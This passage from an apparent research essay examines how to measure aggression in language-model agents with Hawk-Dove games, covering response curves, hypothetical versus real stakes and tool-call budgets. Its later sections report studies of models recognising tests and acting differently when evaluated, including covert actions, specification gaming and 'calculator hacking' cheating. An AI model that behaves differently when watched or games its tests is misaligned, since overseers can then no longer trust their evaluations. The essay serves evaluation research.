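The instruction in the last row should be tested last, because it could also make an agent drop a rule or ignore the other side's losses. A change in behaviour therefore identifies the cause only if the earlier tests have excluded rule-following and concern for the other side's losses. Foster's prompts gave no such instruction, so this explanation remains open for any model whose behaviour stayed flat.

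As Han and colleagues point out, checking that the recorded payoffs were correct does not test whether the models understood the game. The order of the actions can also produce a flat curve near 50 percent, as it did for Nemotron in Foster's experiment.

### A rule against attacking, or concern for the other side

These two causes are easy to confuse, because an agent that cares about the other player may give way at every cost in the test. Suppose it counts each point the program receives as worth w of its own points. By attacking instead of giving way, it gains (V − qC)/2 on average, where q is the program's probability of attacking, and the program loses (V + qC)/2. Attacking is then worthwhile only if

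C < (V/q) × (1 − w)/(1 + w)

With a prize of 4 and a q of 0.5, an agent with no concern for the program switches at a cost of 8. If w is 0.5, the switch point falls to about 2.7, so the agent gives way at every cost from 5 to 20, just as an agent with a rule would. Lowering q to 0.1 separates them. The concerned agent's switch point rises to about 13.3, so it should attack at a cost of 10 and give way at 20, while the agent with a rule gives way at both. (If an agent values both sides' points equally, only the statement that nobody receives the program's points makes a difference.)

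Measuring concern for others separately may not explain the flat curve, though it would be simpler. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three open-weight models fifteen tests of preferences, ten established and five new, with tasks such as dividing money between oneself and someone else. The models also played three games about shared costs and resources against partners whose rules the prompt disclosed. In the tests, all three models gave their own and their partner's payoffs about equal weight. In the games, the estimated weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero, so predictions based on the tests would have greatly overstated how considerate the models were.

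The form of the question matters as well. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models' stated values with the choices they made. The two matched better when the models could say they were neutral or decline to state a preference. When the models could also abstain from the choices, the match largely disappeared. A forced choice between Hawk and Dove could therefore suggest a firm preference in a model that would choose neither if allowed.

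A model can treat a role in its prompt as a rule to follow. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested four fairly small models in 53 invented policy scenarios. In each scenario, four copies of a model played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, and each made one choice, such as whether to pollute. The harmful choices gave each player the highest payoff in 12 scenarios, and the environmentally friendly ones did in the other 41. The prompts varied in whether they described each player's motives and whether they showed the full payoff table.

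When the prompt described motives, the four players almost never all made the harmful choices, even when the payoffs were shown and favoured those choices. When the payoffs were shown without the descriptions, all four players made the harmful choices in 65 to 90 percent of games with two Qwen models. The Mistral model never reached that outcome, and the Llama model behaved almost the same in all four conditions. The measure is strict because all four players must make the harmful choice together. If each did so independently half the time, the outcome would occur in 6 percent of games, so a rate near zero could hide a partial response to the payoffs.

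Even the Qwen models may not have been following the payoffs. In the scenarios where friendly choices paid best, the same change in the prompt lowered the rate at which the larger model reached an equilibrium from 96.1 to 16.6 percent. The prompt without motives told players to act strategically, and the model may have taken this as advice to be selfish regardless of the payoffs. The 12 scenarios where harm was profitable would not have revealed this on their own.

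### Curves that go up and down

An erratic curve may be due to chance. With 20 decisions at each fight cost and a true aggression rate of 50 percent, the margin of error is about 22 points either way, so a steady agent can easily appear to swing between 35 and 65 percent. Rerunning the same conditions can test this. If the peaks move, they were probably noise.

If the peaks stay in the same places, the agent is reacting to something about those particular prompts, such as how the numbers are written. Its behaviour is then harder to predict than that of an agent with a flat curve. An agent that attacks 60 percent of the time at costs of 5, 10 and 20 will probably do much the same at 15. An agent that attacks 80 percent of the time at 10, 20 percent at 12 and 75 percent at 14 could attack at almost any rate at 13, even though 13 is inside the tested range.

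### Unresponsive and unsafe are different findings

A peaceful agent with a flat curve may be behaving as its developers intended. Suppose the prize is 4, the fight cost is 6 and the opponent is a program that attacks half the time. An agent that always gives way earns 1 point on average and causes no fights. An agent that maximises its own score attacks, which earns it 1.5 points on average but causes an average of 3 points of damage. Many developers would give up the extra half point to avoid that damage, especially if the opponent were a person.

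By contrast, an agent that attacks 60 percent of the time at every fight cost does damage in proportion to that cost, so it is most dangerous when restraint matters most. Both agents are equally unresponsive, so a report that gave only the slope of each curve would make them look the same.

Peaceful agents have weaknesses too. A rival that learns an agent always gives way can take every prize. The agent's peacefulness may also depend on conditions that the test held constant, as Claude Sonnet's did in Chupilkin's attack-or-wait game. So even when peaceful behaviour is welcome, it is worth finding out whether a flat curve comes from a general rule or from the particular set-up.

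### Money that nobody pays

Payoffs in a prompt are hypothetical, and people can treat hypothetical money differently from real money. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) asked people to make ten choices between a safe lottery paying $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher amount in each lottery rose from 10 percent to 100 percent over the ten choices. Someone who cared only about average earnings would take the safe lottery four times and then switch to the risky one. Holt and Laury then multiplied all the amounts by 20, 50 or 90, only sometimes paying in cash.

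Participants in the 2002 experiment always made the low-stakes choices first, and Harrison and colleagues objected that this order could have exaggerated the effect of real money. In a 2005 follow-up, Holt and Laury gave 168 new participants only one version each. The table shows the average number of safe choices in both experiments.

| Payoffs multiplied by | 1 | 20 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
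| 2002, real money | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| 2002, hypothetical | – | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2005, real money | 5.7 | 6.7 | – | – |
| 2005, hypothetical | 5.6 | 5.7 | – | – |

Real money made people more cautious as the amounts grew, but hypothetical money did not. In the follow-up, real money at 20 times the original amounts added one safe choice for these participants. It added the same for 48 others who made the low-stakes choices first, so the order can't explain the increase. The results at 50 and 90 times are less certain because they come from only 19 and 18 people. Later experiments with similar tasks have not always found that real payment matters.

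Most people still switched from the safe to the risky lottery as the odds improved, even when the money was hypothetical. They compared the options sensibly and missed only the effect of the overall amount. By analogy, a prompt might show whether an agent weighs the prize against the fight cost, but be poor evidence of what it would do if both were real and a million times larger. The analogy is loose, since some language models do change their choices when hypothetical payoffs are rescaled, and Foster leaves open whether a model experiences such a task as hypothetical.

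Promising models money also seems to have no effect on how well they work. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Average accuracy was 68.6 percent when the prompt offered $0.50 for each correct answer and 68.1 percent when it said there would be no payment. With 3,680 answers in each version, the experiment would probably have detected an average effect of more than about 3 points. Four of the tasks were too easy to leave much room for improvement, but the models had room to improve on Sudoku, where they solved only about a quarter of the puzzles.

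Belotti and colleagues conclude that models cannot hold back effort, because each query triggers a fixed computation. That may be too strong for models that can vary how long they reason before answering. The experiment could hardly have detected a change in reasoning length, since it set reasoning effort to high where that was adjustable and capped the length of every reply. Every version of the prompt also included an instruction to be as accurate as possible, so the money did not change which answer was best. In Hawk-Dove, changing the payoffs can change which action is best. A model could therefore ignore a bonus for good work and still respond to the cost of a fight.

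### What could count as a real stake

Nothing happens to a language model when a prompt says that it has lost 10 points. Other stakes are more consequential for an agent. Reward in training changes the policy, but a deployed agent whose training has ended no longer receives any. Success at the task matters if the agent is trying to do what its user asked. A budget of money or tool calls matters because an agent that runs out can't finish. An operator can also shut an agent down, but a test that threatened this would measure fight cost poorly, because the response would also reflect whatever the model has learned about being shut down.

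Budgets are probably the easiest to use. The experimenter can play the usual game for tool calls, meaning uses of a search engine or another program, and actually take away the calls that the agent loses. The result still depends on what the calls are for. Suppose an agent has 20 calls, needs 22 to finish its job and meets a program that attacks half the time for a prize of 4 calls:

- If the agent gives way, it finishes only when the program also gives way and they share the prize. Its chance is 50 percent.
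- If the agent attacks, it finishes when the program gives way or when it wins the fight. Its chance is 75 percent.

An agent that attacks has a 75 percent chance of finishing whether a lost fight uses up 6 calls or 10, because it can't finish after either loss. An agent that cared only about finishing should therefore attack at every fight cost, so a flat attack rate of 100 percent would be correct. If the agent instead used each remaining call to process one more file, and its user wanted as many files processed as possible, every lost call would matter equally, and the agent should again stop attacking once the fight cost rose above 8 calls.

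Researchers could run the same payoffs twice, once as points in a prompt and once as calls that the agent really loses, to see how much the hypothetical version misses. If the two response curves match, the hypothetical version is probably good enough for that agent.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a real budget won't help if the agent can tell that it is in an experiment and behaves differently as a result. In Chupilkin's war experiment, all 20 models became less willing to attack when told that they were being tested for alignment, and a model may also work out from the prompt that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), used a measure of evaluation awareness that classed 98.9 to 100 percent of the material from traditional tests as a test, compared with 5.38 percent of real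 chats. A payoff table with actions called J and F looks even less like a user's request than most safety tests do.

A model's written reasoning may not show that it has recognised a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mention being tested, and warns that this gives only a lower limit on how often they notice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. For every model, given one test prompt and one deployment prompt, the classifier would tell which was which more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. However, a model can carry this information without using it.

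The evidence on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes work in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being evaluated, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other experiments in which changing a model's awareness of a test had effects that varied in size and direction. Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing statements about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

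We can't assume that an agent will always look more peaceful when it detects a test. It might refuse to attack at every fight cost if it detects a safety test, producing a flat curve, or give the textbook answer if it detects an economics experiment, producing a sensible one. Neither curve would carry over to real use.

One way to check whether a response depends on how the game is presented is to write the same game twice, once as an abstract table and once as an ordinary piece of work. Sobotka and colleagues did this by presenting their two-action games as a chief executive's financial decisions, with the same payoffs and history of moves. For an aggression test, the important comparison is how steeply the attack rate changes with fight cost in each version. If the realistic version raises the attack rate by 10 points at every fight cost, the agent still responds to cost in the same way.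 If it flattens the curve, the response in the abstract version was specific to that presentation.

### From a game to a deployed agent

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how the same agent responds to fight costs both in a game and in an agentic task, where it uses tools over many steps. The closest evidence is about whether a model's choices in one game predict its choices in another. Abels and colleagues estimated each model's priorities and typical mistakes from its choices in one of their three games, then used these estimates to predict its choices in the other two. In most cases, these predictions were at least as accurate as predictions that assumed the model followed its instructions perfectly.

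This is encouraging because the preference tests had transferred so poorly, but the comparison used only models with written instructions about what to value, so some of the consistency probably came from those instructions. Even the instructions' effect varied between games. When the prompt told models to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment was 0.99 out of 1 in one game and 0.42 in another.

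Evidence from outside games suggests that it helps to test agents in situations taken from real use. For each new GPT-5 model, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new one write the next reply, and used the results to predict whether 20 kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. In the categories where they could compare this method with OpenAI's usual tests, it predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time when the rate changed by at least half. The usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

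The same method could test aggression. An experimenter would collect recorded tasks in which an agent and a rival competed for the same resource, change only the stated cost of a conflict and let the agent take its next step. Tool use would make this difficult. The OpenAI study's worst prediction underestimated the rate of a form of cheating called calculator hacking by a factor of 21, mostly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), which examines simulated markets for AI agents, likewise warns that the simulated environment partly creates the behaviour that researchers later attribute to the agent.

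A response curve predicts behaviour better than a single score. Suppose an agent attacks 90 percent of the time at a fight cost of 7 and 10 percent of the time at 12, 16 and 20. Someone who had tested only a cost of 7 would expect frequent attacks at 18, while someone with the whole curve would expect few. The second prediction assumes that the attack rate changes smoothly between tested costs, which is reasonable for this agent but would not be for an erratic one. Neither person has any evidence about a cost of 5,000, which is far outside the tested range.

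The curve also does not cover situations in which the agent has options besides Hawk and Dove. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) cites an experiment by List in which people were less generous to the other player in a dictator game once they could take money as well as give it. A deployed agent can often ask its user, wait or look for the resource elsewhere. With those options, it may fight at a very different rate from an agent without them, even if the prize and the fight cost are the same.
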